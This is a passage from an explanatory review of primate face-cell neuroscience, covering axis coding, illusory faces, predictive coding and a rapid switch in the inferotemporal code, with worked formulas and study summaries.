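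This shows that a simple weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the monkey's brain extracts it this way. Chang and Tsao recorded the cells one after another, for instance, while a brain would have to use cells that fire at the same time and may share some of their noise.

In their *Commentary* on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) object to the claim that it had "cracked the code" for recognising individual faces. They write that neuroscientists had proposed population codes for faces long before, and that nobody had seriously defended the idea of one cell per face. The second objection is fair for grandmother cells but less so for stored examples. A cell that stores an example still responds to similar faces, and several well-known models of object recognition use such units. The axis result was therefore a test between two ideas that researchers took seriously. However,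 according to *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, it at first applied only to faces that the monkeys didn't know.

### What drives a face cell when there is no face?

The formula also doesn't explain why a face cell responds more to faces than to other objects. In the example, b is 20, so the average face evokes 20 spikes a second, while a chair might evoke 2. Every picture in the set was a face, and a regression can't estimate a weight for a feature that never varies. If the cell responds to two dark spots in a pale oval, and every face has them, b includes their whole effect.

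To find out what a face cell encodes, experimenters have to show it things other than faces. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded responses to hundreds of objects from cells in and around the face patches. The cells responded to non-face objects, such as clocks and chairs, to varying degrees, and the pattern of these responses predicted how face-selective a cell was. Colour and simple measures of shape couldn't explain this link, but the features in deep networks trained on objects in general could. The responses to objects also gave some information about a cell's tuning that responses to faces did not.

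These responses to objects could be a by-product of face detection, because a cell that detects faces might fire weakly to anything slightly similar. Ruling this out would require non-face pictures that drive face cells as strongly as faces do.

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used pictures of this kind in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*. They evolved the images with a generative network, using the sort of search that Kreiman describes. The main analysis used 39 images evolved for face cells in the middle patch ML of four monkeys, and 47 evolved for neurons that did not prefer faces. On the whole, the images evolved for face cells drove those cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One recording site fired 26 spikes a second above background in response to human faces and 18 to monkey faces, but 64 to its evolved images.

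Bardon and colleagues then asked people what they saw. For images evolved for face cells, the most common one-word description was "monkey", at 14%, and "face" made up only 4%. They also asked directly whether there was a face in each picture and had people rate its "faceness" from 1 to 5:

| Pictures | Said there was a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the generative network | 84% | 3.1 |
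| Images evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn photographs are an important control. The network can't produce realistic pictures, but most people still recognised a face after the network had redrawn it. This suggests that crudeness alone doesn't explain why people failed to see faces in the evolved images.

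The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a face cell fires only when the animal sees a face. Bardon and colleagues point out some gaps. The cells were in monkeys but the judges were human, so the monkeys might have seen more of a face in these images than people did. A group of cells might also represent the category "face" even if no single cell does. And a cell that responds to features not unique to faces can still serve to detect faces, if monkeys rarely see those features elsewhere.

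### Illusory faces

The wall socket that the toy detector classified as a face also looks like one to people. This illusion, called face pareidolia, lets researchers test whether face cells respond to what makes something look like a face. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) recorded from 208 sites in central IT cortex and 163 in anterior IT cortex, in a total of eight monkeys. The recording at each site combined the spikes of several neighbouring neurons. The monkeys saw 100 pictures of objects with an illusory face and 100 of the same kinds of object without one.

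Sites with a face d′ above 1 also preferred illusory faces to the matched objects, though less strongly. Their average d′ for illusory faces was 0.30 in central IT cortex and 0.53 in anterior IT cortex. Sites that were more selective for real faces also tended to be more selective for illusory ones, with correlations of 0.70 in central IT and 0.61 in anterior IT.

How convincing people find an illusory face explains little of how strongly face cells respond to it. This is evidence against the idea that face cells respond to whatever looks like a face, since they should then respond most to the most convincing illusions. Sharma and colleagues used 200 pictures that people had rated from 0 ("cannot see a face") to 10 ("easily see a face"). At face-selective sites, these ratings explained about 0% of the variation in responses in central IT cortex and about 2% in anterior IT cortex. A weighted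 sum of the responses at all sites predicted slightly more of the variation in the ratings, 2.5% in central IT and 6.7% in anterior IT. Noise was not the main reason these figures were low, because the data were reliable enough to predict up to 61% and 78%.

Sharma and colleagues also cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which removes the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. People then found it much harder to see a face, but the face cells still preferred the shuffled illusory faces to the shuffled controls. When the quarters appeared one at a time, most of the preference came from those with the "eyes", which are just parts of an object, perhaps a knob or a round hole. This resembles the early response to a single eye that Issa and DiCarlo found in the patch PL.

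Bardon and colleagues found that the firing of face cells had an average correlation of 0.44 with the faceness ratings of natural pictures. This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' result, but Bardon's pictures ranged from portraits to objects that look nothing like a face, while Sharma and colleagues compared illusory faces only with each other. A cell can respond quite differently to portraits and chairs without its firing indicating which illusory faces look more like faces.

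In people, illusory and real faces activate much the same places in the brain. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, studied 44 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes, with 2,695 recording contacts. They used the same kind of rhythm test as Laurent and colleagues, but every sixth picture was a face in some sequences and a face-like object in others. Of the contacts selective for face-like objects, 89% were also selective for human faces. Responses to face-like objects began early and were much weaker than responses to human faces, but had a similar time course.

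These results are compatible with the monkey data, even though Cerrahoğlu and colleagues take them as evidence that people perceive illusory faces with the same circuits as real ones. Each contact is 2 millimetres long and measures the combined electrical field of many neurons, so real and illusory faces could activate different cells near the same contact, or the same cells for different reasons. The patients didn't see shuffled versions, so the study can't distinguish a response to eye-like parts from a response to the whole arrangement. It does show that the illusion isn't confined to a few face regions, because selective responses extended into the anterior temporal lobe, which is difficult to measure with fMRI.

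### A face that ought to be there

The features that drive face cells can lie outside the outline of the face. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, two monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point while large photographs of scenes appeared in different positions. This let the experimenters map which part of a photograph drove the cells when it fell in their receptive fields. As expected, the cells in ML responded most to the parts with faces.

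The cells also responded to hidden faces. In photographs of people with boxes in front of their faces, or wearing masks, baskets or paper bags, the cells fired more to the covered faces than to the rest of the scene. A bit of visible neck or hair might have caused this, so the experimenters pasted the same non-face object into a picture twice, once above a body and once somewhere else. The object evoked a larger response above the body. In a further test with the surroundings removed, non-face objects drove the cells only when there was a body below. Adding a body made no difference to the response to a real face, possibly because that response was already close to its maximum.

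The same object in the same part of the visual field may or may not activate a face cell, depending on what is next to it. The experimenters concluded that face cells respond to where a face ought to be. Headless bodies support this, because they activated the cells most when the missing head would have been in the receptive field, even if the body was on its side or upside down. But the cells also responded to feet, especially those of upside-down bodies. A description such as "the end of a body" would cover both heads and feet, and would require the cell to encode less about anatomy.

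The responses to hidden faces came about 30 to 40 milliseconds later than those to visible ones, a delay long enough for signals from elsewhere in the brain, possibly including feedback, to contribute.

### Faces in a map of objects

If face cells respond in varying degrees to all sorts of objects, a space of faces alone is too small to describe their responses. Bao, She and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, built a space for objects in general. They passed pictures through a deep feedforward network trained to classify objects and reduced the activity of its units to a small number of dimensions. They found that single IT cells project objects onto axes of this space, so the formula r = c·f + b applies again, with f now describing any object.

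Cells with similar axes also tend to lie near each other, and together they form a map. Its two main dimensions roughly separate living from non-living things and stubby shapes from spiky ones. The face patches occupy the quadrant for living, stubby things. On this view, they are ordinary regions of a larger map and are named after faces because faces happen to fall in their quadrant.

If a face cell has just one axis in the map's object space, experimenters should find the same axis whether they measure it with faces or with other objects. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this with 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of other objects. They used the network AlexNet to describe each picture with 60 numbers, then fitted two axes for each cell, one from the faces alone and one from the objects alone.

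The cells' object axes differed from their face axes. In the two main dimensions, the object axes mostly pointed towards the quadrant where faces lie, with a standard deviation in angle of 37 degrees. The face axes of the same cells varied widely in direction, with a standard deviation of 82 degrees. Across 151 cells in ML, the correlation between object-axis and face-axis weights was 0.16 for the first dimension and −0.07 for the second. A cell's object axis did not predict its responses to faces at all, nor did its face axis predict its responses to objects. In one cell, the two axes pointed in opposite directions, although each explained more than half of the variation in responses to its own kind of picture.

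Shi and colleagues tested whether the difference between the face and object axes could result simply from fitting a formula to two distant clusters of pictures. They ran the same analysis on artificial units from AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction. The face and object axes of these units were correlated, so the method can detect a shared axis when there is one.

These results conflict less with those of Vinken and colleagues than they appear to. A cell whose object axis points towards faces will respond more to round, face-like objects and even more to faces. Its responses to objects therefore predict whether it prefers faces, but not necessarily which faces it prefers. Tuning to differences between faces needs its own axis. Averaging over the whole response also hides that the face axis starts close to the object axis and only later turns away from it.

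Axis tuning may extend beyond faces and beyond IT cortex. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* proposes that many neurons in V4, an earlier area, respond along an axis between the images that activate them most and those that activate them least. If so, late areas would differ from earlier ones mainly in what their axes represent.

### Can an axis have a name?

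Single cells look hard to interpret on the evidence so far, because their axes combine several features and some features have no names. The best argument that single cells can be interpreted comes from Irina Higgins and colleagues, including Chang and Tsao, who in 2021 compared face cells with a type of network called a β-VAE.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The first turns a picture into a short list of numbers, its latent variables, and the second tries to redraw the picture from them. The first network doesn't output exact values. For each latent variable it gives a mean μ and a variance σ², and the second network receives a random number drawn from that range. In a β-VAE, training minimises

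error in the redrawn picture + β × (sum of the costs of the latent variables)

where the cost of one latent variable is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A latent variable that ignores the picture can always have μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and then its cost is zero. One that gives a precise value, such as μ = 1 with σ² = 0.01, costs about 2.3. Information is therefore expensive, and a larger β makes it more so. The network can afford to use a latent variable only if it improves the drawing enough to be worth the cost.

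This pressure often puts different sources of variation into different latent variables. After a network has been trained on faces, without labels for age or gender, a researcher can change one latent variable and see only the person's apparent age change in the redrawn pictures, or only their gender.

Higgins and colleagues found that many face cells each corresponded closely to a single latent variable. The match was better than for the shape and appearance dimensions that Chang and Tsao had used or for networks trained to classify. They could also use the responses of only a handful of cells to reconstruct faces that were new to the network.

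This is consistent with the earlier finding that the average face cell is tuned to about six dimensions, because the number of dimensions depends on the choice of coordinates. The example cell with c = (4, 3, 0) depends on both the width of the face and the thickness of the eyebrows. If we define a new dimension as 0.8 times the width plus 0.6 times the thickness, the same cell has a weight of 5 on this dimension and zero on all the others at right angles to it. Finding such a dimension for each cell separately is trivial. The result of Higgins and colleagues is interesting because one set of dimensions, learned from pictures without any recordings, suited many cells at once.

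The formula doesn't guarantee that the latent variables will match categories people use, and training with a different β or a different random start can give a different set. People name the variables by looking at the redrawn pictures, so a variable called "age" might actually track skin texture and hairline height, which usually change together as people get older. More importantly, the comparison used only faces. A cell could match "age" perfectly among faces and still fire to a clock, and no latent variable in the β-VAE could reveal this.

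### The problem with narrow sets of pictures

The same difficulty affects most of the names researchers have given to face cells. The cells in ML look like face detectors when tested with a few dozen pictures of faces and objects. They look like measures of shape when the set contains only faces, and they seem to respond to where a head should be when the pictures are photographs of whole scenes. Each description can predict responses to the kind of picture it is based on, but it may not hold for other kinds. Shi and colleagues found, for example, that the axis from one kind of picture did not help predict responses to the other.

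How the cells were selected adds to the problem. Before showing any generated faces, Chang and Tsao tested cells with 16 real faces and 80 other objects, and kept those that responded more to the faces. This is a sensible way to study how the brain distinguishes faces, but it leaves out neurons that failed the test and might still have carried information about faces.

Larger image sets help, but every set is biased in some way. The generative network that Bardon and colleagues used can produce some images more easily than others. An object space built with a deep network depends on the photographs used to train it and the categories people chose for them. Searching for the image that drives a cell hardest is a good way to disprove the claim that the cell responds only to faces, but it is a poor guide to how the cell normally responds, because the search may find an image that no monkey would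 ever see.

Even a correct description of a cell isn't enough to know what its firing means, because that also depends on how common faces are. Suppose a cell fires strongly to 90% of faces and to 5% of other things. In an experiment where half the pictures are faces, a strong response means that there is a face on the screen about 95% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose the monkey is back in its group, where perhaps one glance in 20 lands on a face:

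(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

The cell's tuning is exactly the same, but slightly more than half of its strong responses are now to something other than a face.

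## What do feedback loops add?

Most of the tuning described so far was measured by counting a cell's spikes over a single window, often from about 50 to 200 milliseconds after a picture appears. If the tuning changes within that window, the count mixes two different responses. Feedback that reaches a cell after its first spikes could cause such a change.

The shortest loops run within one area, where neighbouring cells excite and inhibit each other. Longer loops run between areas. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* notes that almost every cortical area that receives connections from another also sends some back. The longest loop passes through the outside world. When a monkey moves its eyes, the image shifts on its retina and the input to every stage changes. A signal can go round a local loop in under 10 milliseconds and travel to the next area and back in about 20, but an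 eye movement usually takes well over 100 milliseconds to begin.

### Predictive coding

The best-known theory of what the loops between areas do is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed for the visual cortex in 1999. As Rao, Sathish and colleagues describe the theory in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025), connections from a later area to an earlier one carry a prediction of the earlier area's activity. Connections in the other direction carry the prediction error, the part of the activity that the prediction missed. The later area uses this error to correct its estimate within a fraction of a second. The system also learns from the error by slowly adjusting the connections.

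In its simplest form, the theory needs two formulas:

e = x − Wr

Δr = η(Wᵀe − λr)

Here x is the activity in the earlier area, r is the later area's estimate of what caused it, and W holds the weights that turn the estimate into a prediction. The error e is x minus the prediction. In the second formula, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the error travels up through the same weights that carry the prediction down. The number η sets the size of each correction, and λ makes the estimate decay unless the input supports it.

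Take one cell in each area, with W = 2, x = 4, η = 0.1 and λ = 0, and start from r = 0:

| Step | Prediction (2r) | Error (4 − 2r) | Change in r (0.1 × 2 × error) | New r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 1.57 |

After the third step the error is 0.86. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so r approaches 2 and the error approaches zero. With λ = 1, the estimate would settle at 1.6, leaving an error of 0.8. An experimenter recording from a cell that signals e would see a strong response that fades while the picture stays on the screen, whereas the response of a cell that signals r would grow.

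The loop achieves nothing special in this example, because a feedforward unit with a weight of ½ would get from 4 to 2 in one step. It becomes more interesting when two estimates compete to explain the same input. Suppose the earlier area has a cell for a dark spot (x₁) and a cell for the outline of a head (x₂). In the later area, a face cell F predicts both the spot and the outline, and a button cell B predicts only the spot:

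e₁ = x₁ − (F + B)

e₂ = x₂ − F

When a face appears, x₁ = x₂ = 1. At first both errors are 1, and both cells become more active. But as F rises, it accounts for the spot as well as the outline, and B falls back to zero. If the spot appears without an outline, B rises and stays up. So B's early response indicates a spot, while its later response indicates a spot that doesn't belong to a face.

In *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding*, Dora, Bohte and Pennartz (2021) stacked loops like these into a four-area network and trained it on 2,000 small photographs of aeroplanes and cars. For each batch of pictures, every area corrected its estimates 20 times, and then the network adjusted its weights once. Each area had to match the prediction from the area above as well as predict the area below. The researchers kept activity low by subtracting a constant instead of λr, and they didn't let activity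 fall below zero.

They measured how selective each unit was for particular images with a statistic called excess kurtosis:

κ = (average of (response − mean response)⁴) / (standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A unit that responds equally to half of the pictures and not at all to the rest scores −2, while one that responds to a single picture in a hundred scores about 95. The average score rose from each area to the next, even in networks without pressure to keep activity low. In the first area, many units came to prefer edges at particular angles without being designed to. A simple classifier could also tell aeroplanes from cars slightly better using responses from the fourth area than using those from earlier areas.

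Stacked predictive loops are therefore enough to produce rising selectivity, but it is doubtful that the loops cause it. Dora and his co-authors explain that selectivity rises because a unit in a later area responds only to a particular combination of features in the area before, and the same explanation works for a feedforward stack. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on *which* pictures a unit responds to, so a unit that fires to five unrelated photographs can score as high as one that fires to five photographs of the same car. The training set had no category of faces, and the experiment doesn't show that such a network would develop face units.

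### Loops through the world

In predictive coding, the estimate changes until it matches the input. An animal can also reduce an error by changing the input. This is the starting point of perceptual control theory, which the American engineer William Powers set out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. According to Powers, behaviour is the means by which an animal keeps its perceptions at the values it wants, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees:

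error = reference − perception

The reference is the wanted value. The error drives an action, which changes the world and so alters the perception. Suppose a monkey wants to keep another monkey's face in the centre of its view, and the face moves 10 degrees to the right. If each correction turns the eyes by half the remaining error, the face will be 5 degrees off centre after one correction, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three.

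Powers arranged such loops in a hierarchy. Each higher loop controls a quantity that the brain computes from lower ones, and its output sets the references of the loops below it. For example, a loop that keeps a face in view would set the target eye position for a lower loop, which would set the target muscle tension for a still lower one. Powers put the perception of light intensity at the bottom, then sensations such as colour, then configurations, meaning arrangements of parts. A face cell would fit at this third level, as the signal that a configuration loop controls.

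The theory has reasonable behavioural support in simple tasks. When people try to keep a cursor on a target while a computer pushes it away, their hand movements closely mirror the pushes, even though they aren't shown the pushes separately. There is also neural evidence at the lowest level, where reflexes that keep a muscle at a set length work much like Powers's loops. Evidence is missing for anything as complex as a face. Nobody has identified a cell that holds the wanted value for a face, or one that compares that value with a face cell's firing.

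Some findings are compatible with the theory but don't favour it. Rao and colleagues cite recordings from mice in which activity in most of the cortex, including areas usually called sensory, reveals a movement 25 milliseconds before it starts. Any theory in which movement commands reach the sensory areas would predict this, including Rao's extension of predictive coding to action. The recordings from face patches help little, because experimenters usually make the monkeys keep their eyes on a fixed point and change the pictures themselves, which removes most of the loop that Powers was interested in. A fairer test would let the monkey look around freely, move the face away from where the monkey wants it, and check whether any cell's firing follows the difference between the two positions.

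### Do face cells signal prediction errors?

The button cell B in the example responds to a part at first and later responds more when the part is out of place. Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, found a similar change in recordings from two monkeys. They measured activity at 115 sites in posterior IT cortex, where the patch PL lies, 70 in central IT and 40 in anterior IT.

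Issa and his co-authors made the pictures by moving the parts of one monkey's face around inside its outline. Early responses in posterior IT depend mainly on an eye in an outline, so some unnatural arrangements also evoked strong early responses there, such as a "cyclops" with one eye in the middle. They chose 21 pictures that each evoked more than 90% of the early response to the intact face. Only eight of these could have been a face seen from the front; the other 13 had impossible arrangements.

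In the first part of the response, from 60 to 90 milliseconds after the picture appeared, 66% of posterior sites responded more to the natural arrangements. Between 100 and 130 milliseconds, only 34% did. Responses to natural arrangements had fallen by 18% on average, while responses to the unnatural ones had stayed about the same. In anterior IT, 78% of sites responded more to the natural arrangements in both periods.

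The effect is small compared with the cells' preference for faces. In the later period, the median d′ at posterior sites was −0.12 for natural against unnatural arrangements and 0.96 for faces against objects, so these were still face cells by the usual test. The change remained when the researchers matched the early responses separately at each site, and when they compared only pictures with the same number of parts. Ordinary shifts of attention are an unlikely cause because the change came too early.

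Issa and his co-authors then fitted several small network models to the average responses. A model whose cells signalled prediction errors reproduced the drop in posterior IT, but purely feedforward models and models with normalisation or inhibition between neighbours didn't. There was also a suggestive link between areas. Pictures that evoked strong early responses in central IT tended to evoke weak later responses in posterior IT, with a correlation of −0.52 across 20 pictures. Early and later responses within posterior IT were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

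This correlation doesn't show which way the signal went, because anything that makes a picture more face-like could raise the early response in one area and lower the later response in the other. The researchers accept that loops within posterior IT could have produced the change, alone or together with feedback, and that they had too little data to settle on a model. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to silence the later areas while recording from posterior IT.

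A different approach is to teach monkeys what to expect. Schwiedrzik and Freiwald (2017), in *High-Level Prediction Signals in a Low-Level Area of the Macaque Face-Processing Hierarchy*, trained monkeys on nine pairs of faces that always appeared in the same order, so the first face predicted the second. They then showed a second face that differed from the predicted one. Cells in the patch ML signalled the difference between the predicted face and the one that appeared.

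ML cells normally respond to particular views of a head, but their error signals were specific to a person's identity and tolerated changes of view, as cells in the later patch AM do. In the formula e = x − Wr, the error has one entry for each cell in the earlier area, so one would expect the errors in ML to concern views. The review *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* adds that errors about the angle of the head faded sooner than errors about identity. This would make sense if ML could correct an error about the view by itself but needed later patches to correct one about identity.

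The result fits one side of a disagreement about where the brain computes surprise. *Rapid computation of high-level visual surprise* compares two views. In the classical view, each area computes errors in its own features. In the other, later areas compute most of the surprise and relay it to earlier ones. *Predictions enable top-down pattern separation in the macaque face-processing hierarchy* also argues for relayed predictions, based on comparisons between expected faces and faces shown without context.

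Petro and Muckli (2018), in *Forecasting Faces in the Cortex*, welcomed Schwiedrzik and Freiwald's result partly because predictive coding still lacked key neuronal evidence. But monkeys don't normally see faces in fixed pairs, so the signals in that experiment could be a product of the training. In comments published with *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, the reviewers contrasted such trained pairs with predictions based on how a face is laid out, which they considered more natural. The two studies have different weaknesses, and together they are stronger evidence for error-like signals in face patches than either is alone, but they don't show that prediction is the main job of the feedback connections.

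### Harder pictures take longer

If feedback loops are useful, they should matter most for pictures that a single forward pass handles badly. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for such pictures by comparing monkeys and people with a feedforward network. They then recorded from IT cortex while monkeys viewed pictures that both monkeys and the network recognised easily, and pictures that only the monkeys recognised easily.

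For the second group, it took about 30 milliseconds longer before a weighted sum of IT cell activity could identify the object. Feedforward networks also predicted the later part of the IT response worse than the early part. Both results would be expected if the brain passes signals from a difficult picture round a loop a few more times. But much deeper feedforward networks and shallow networks with loops both predicted the late responses better than shallow feedforward networks did. The extra processing could therefore consist of more steps in a row.

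A delay alone can't show where the extra signals come from. Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast recurrent processing via ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, tested one possible source by silencing part of the frontal lobe with a drug while recording from monkeys' IT cortex. With that area silenced, IT responses later than 150 milliseconds carried less information about the objects, and the monkeys made more mistakes on pictures that normally take longer to solve. This is the strongest kind of evidence for a long loop, because the experimenters interrupted the loop and the monkeys' performance got worse. However, the study concerns objects in general and a fairly late part of the response.

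Indirect evidence suggests the same thing happens in people. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combined brain scans with electrical recordings from the scalp, and found that recurrent activity affects early visual cortex first and then a later object area, where it shifts the representation from features of medium complexity to more complex ones.

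### A code that changes in 20 milliseconds

The experiment by Shi and colleagues described in the previous section showed that a face cell can have one preferred axis for objects and a different one for faces. The researchers calculated those axes from the cell's whole response. When they recalculated them in 20-millisecond windows, they found that the cell starts with nearly the same axis for both.

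The researchers recorded from ML and AM in three monkeys, using probes that pick up hundreds of neurons at once. All the pictures were greyscale, and each stayed on for 150 milliseconds. One monkey saw only 1,050 of the 1,525 faces. To compare two axes a and b, the researchers used cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if the axes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

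In ML, the similarity between the face and object axes was positive from 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and both axes pointed towards the part of object space where faces lie. Such an axis is useful for detecting faces. After about 100 milliseconds the similarity became negative, because the face axis reversed in the two main dimensions of object space while the object axis stayed where it was. The reversal was clear in 62% of ML cells and 57% of AM cells, and it took less than 20 milliseconds across the population.

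Averaging over the whole response hides this. Suppose a cell fires at 20 + 5f spikes a second early on and at 20 − 5f later, where f is a face's position along the main dimension. For a face with f = 2, the rates are 30 and then 10. For a face with f = −2, they are 10 and then 30. If the two periods are equally long, both faces give an average of 20, and the cell seems not to distinguish them.

The cells also became tuned to features they had ignored before. One cell's new direction ran from faces with close-set eyes and a sharp chin to faces with wide-set eyes and a round chin. Accounting for 90% of the variation in the population's responses to faces took an average of 79 dimensions in the early period (80 to 100 milliseconds) and 91 in the later one (120 to 140 milliseconds).

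Responses to faces became sparser as well, meaning that fewer cells accounted for most of the activity. The measure was

sparseness = 1 − (sum of rates)² / (N × sum of squared rates)

where N is the number of cells. Four cells that all fire at 5 spikes a second give 1 − 400/400 = 0. If one fires at 20 and the others are silent, the result is 1 − 400/1,600 = 0.75.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the later code is better for telling faces apart by reconstructing faces from 332 cells in ML and 154 in AM. They used early responses, late responses or a combination, always over the same total length of time, and compared how close each reconstruction came to the best one their image generator could produce. Early responses gave better reconstructions when only a few cells were used, but late and combined responses did better with many cells.

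This crossover makes sense if early tuning is strong but similar from cell to cell. A few cells then give a good measurement of the main ways faces differ, but the next hundred add little because they mostly measure the same things. Late tuning is more varied, so each extra cell can add new information. A simulation with 5 feature dimensions in the early period and 60 in the late one produced the same pattern. The late advantage also persisted for artificial faces whose main features the researchers had held fixed, so it can't come only from those features.

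The two codes are so different that a formula fitted to early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa. Any brain area that reads identity from these cells must therefore account for the time since the picture appeared, or rely mostly on either the early or the late responses.

The reversal in AM seems to contradict Issa and his co-authors, who found stable preferences in anterior IT. But their late window ended at 130 milliseconds, and AM switches later than ML, so they may have stopped measuring too soon. They also compared natural with unnatural arrangements, while Shi and colleagues compared ordinary faces with each other. The results are more alike in the earlier patches, where in both studies the first response favours what is typical of faces and the later one removes or reverses that preference.

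### What causes the switch?

The switch doesn't seem to happen because cells tire after firing strongly, which would be the simplest explanation. Shi and colleagues tested this and several other explanations that wouldn't need a circuit. The 100 non-face pictures that drove the cells best, such as animal bodies with the heads greyed out, evoked a mean response 1.29 times as strong as the 100 faces that drove them least, yet only the faces caused a switch. Some degraded pictures of faces also caused one, despite evoking weak responses. A model cell whose threshold rose after a strong response kept nearly the same axis. Differences in fine detail between faces and objects didn't explain the result either.

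The remaining possible cause is signals from other cells. AM reversed later than ML, whereas one might expect it to reverse first if its feedback caused the reversal in ML. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably a loop within the local circuit. They also trained a small network of 100 interconnected units and found that lateral inhibition, in which units suppress their neighbours, can reverse a pattern of activity.

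Suppressing neighbouring cells can reverse a pattern of activity. For example, five cells in a row might receive inputs of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, measured as differences from the average. If each cell then subtracts the activity of the cells on either side of it, the fourth cell goes from 1 to 1 − (0 + 2) = −1, and the second from −1 to −1 − (−2 + 0) = 1. The fourth cell was more active than the second but is now less active. However, the researchers trained their network to reverse its input, so it shows only that such a circuit could do this, and doesn't establish that ML contains one.

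The argument from timing also has a gap. AM reverses too late for its reversed response to cause the switch in ML, but its first response could still be the cause. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* reports that AM begins to respond to faces after about 85 milliseconds, and a signal needs about 10 milliseconds to get back to ML. AM could therefore send ML an ordinary "face present" signal in time for the switch and reverse its own response later. Feedforward inhibition that arrives by a slower route might also cause the switch, without any loop. Shi and colleagues reasonably argue that a change in the whole population's code is more than features arriving at different times, but a delayed inhibitory signal would do more than add features.

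In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Tsao, the senior researcher on the study, says that early findings favour local circuits over feedback from later areas, but that her team "don't have clinching evidence". The most direct test would be to silence AM and see whether ML still switches.

### One code for objects, or a special one for faces?

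The switch may explain why the dispute over face cells has lasted so long. Some researchers hold that face patches use a special code for faces, while others, including Vinken and colleagues, hold that face cells use the same general code for everything. Shi and colleagues find the general code in the first 50 milliseconds or so of the response, and a code specific to faces after that. Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that the two theories came from looking at the same thing at different times.

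This is a good answer to which axis the cells use, but it doesn't settle whether the machinery is special to faces. Shi and colleagues also recorded from neurons outside the face patches and found that many changed axis for the kind of picture they preferred, though usually less strongly and less consistently. If neurons do this throughout IT cortex, the late code is specific to faces, but the circuit that produces it may be a general one that happens to work on faces in these patches.

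The purpose of the switch is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues describe it as a change from detecting a face to identifying it, and the better reconstructions support that view. Johannes Fahrenfort, another psychologist who was not part of the team, suggests it could instead reflect a change in how the brain organises the picture, or in what the animal consciously sees.

Illusory faces might help to decide between these. The researchers scored each picture by how strongly the pattern of activity across cells reversed between 60–80 and 100–120 milliseconds. Human and monkey faces scored high, dog faces varied, and illusory faces showed weaker reversals. Tsao predicts that the switch will happen whenever the viewer sees the object as a face. Testing this requires monkeys that can report what they see, but the monkeys in the experiment only had to keep their eyes still.

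### Familiar faces

Learning changes the late response as well. Two years before the switching study, an overlapping team compared responses to familiar and unfamiliar monkey faces in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*. They recorded from AM and two other patches: PR, in the neighbouring perirhinal cortex, which is important for memory, and TP, at the front tip of the temporal lobe. The familiar faces were of monkeys that the subjects knew personally or had seen daily in pictures and videos for at least a month.

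At first, AM cells used the same axis for familiar and unfamiliar faces. After about 105 milliseconds, the axis for familiar faces changed direction. A cell might then respond most to a familiar face in the middle of its old axis, which a simple increase or decrease in firing could not produce. The same change occurred later in PR and hardly at all in TP. A formula fitted to unfamiliar faces could reconstruct familiar ones from the early responses but did badly with the late ones.

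The overall strength of the response did not reliably indicate familiarity. Cells responded less to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones when about two thirds of the faces were familiar, but more when only 36 of 1,036 were. The change of axis was the same in both conditions. A separate signal of familiarity appeared earlier, from about 95 milliseconds in AM, as a shift in the pattern of responses across cells that left the axes unchanged.

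In this study, the researchers interrupted a loop by silencing PR with a drug while recording from AM. This changed how strongly many AM cells fired, so PR does influence them, but their axes for familiar faces still changed direction at the usual time. Feedback from PR therefore doesn't cause that change. Cells in ML also had different axes for familiar faces, which suggests that memories of faces are spread over several patches. The researchers speculate that a separate late code lets the brain fill in a known face from a poor view of it without distorting how it sees strangers.

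### Are loops necessary?

A preference for faces doesn't require feedback loops. As a control, Shi and colleagues picked the 126 most face-selective units from one layer of AlexNet, a purely feedforward network trained to classify objects but not to favour faces. These units scored between 0.23 and 0.46 on the kind of index that Duyck and colleagues used, so they responded roughly 1.6 to 2.7 times as strongly to faces as to non-faces. This is a weak preference compared with that of the best face cells.

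The timing of the brain's responses supports the same conclusion. PL's preference for faces appears within the first 40 milliseconds of its response, and the general code in ML is clearest before the switch. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* argues that feedback is important when an object is hidden or degraded, but acknowledges that the first IT responses are enough to identify objects in clear view. It also notes that feedback between neighbouring areas can act within 10 milliseconds, so even an early response may involve loops.

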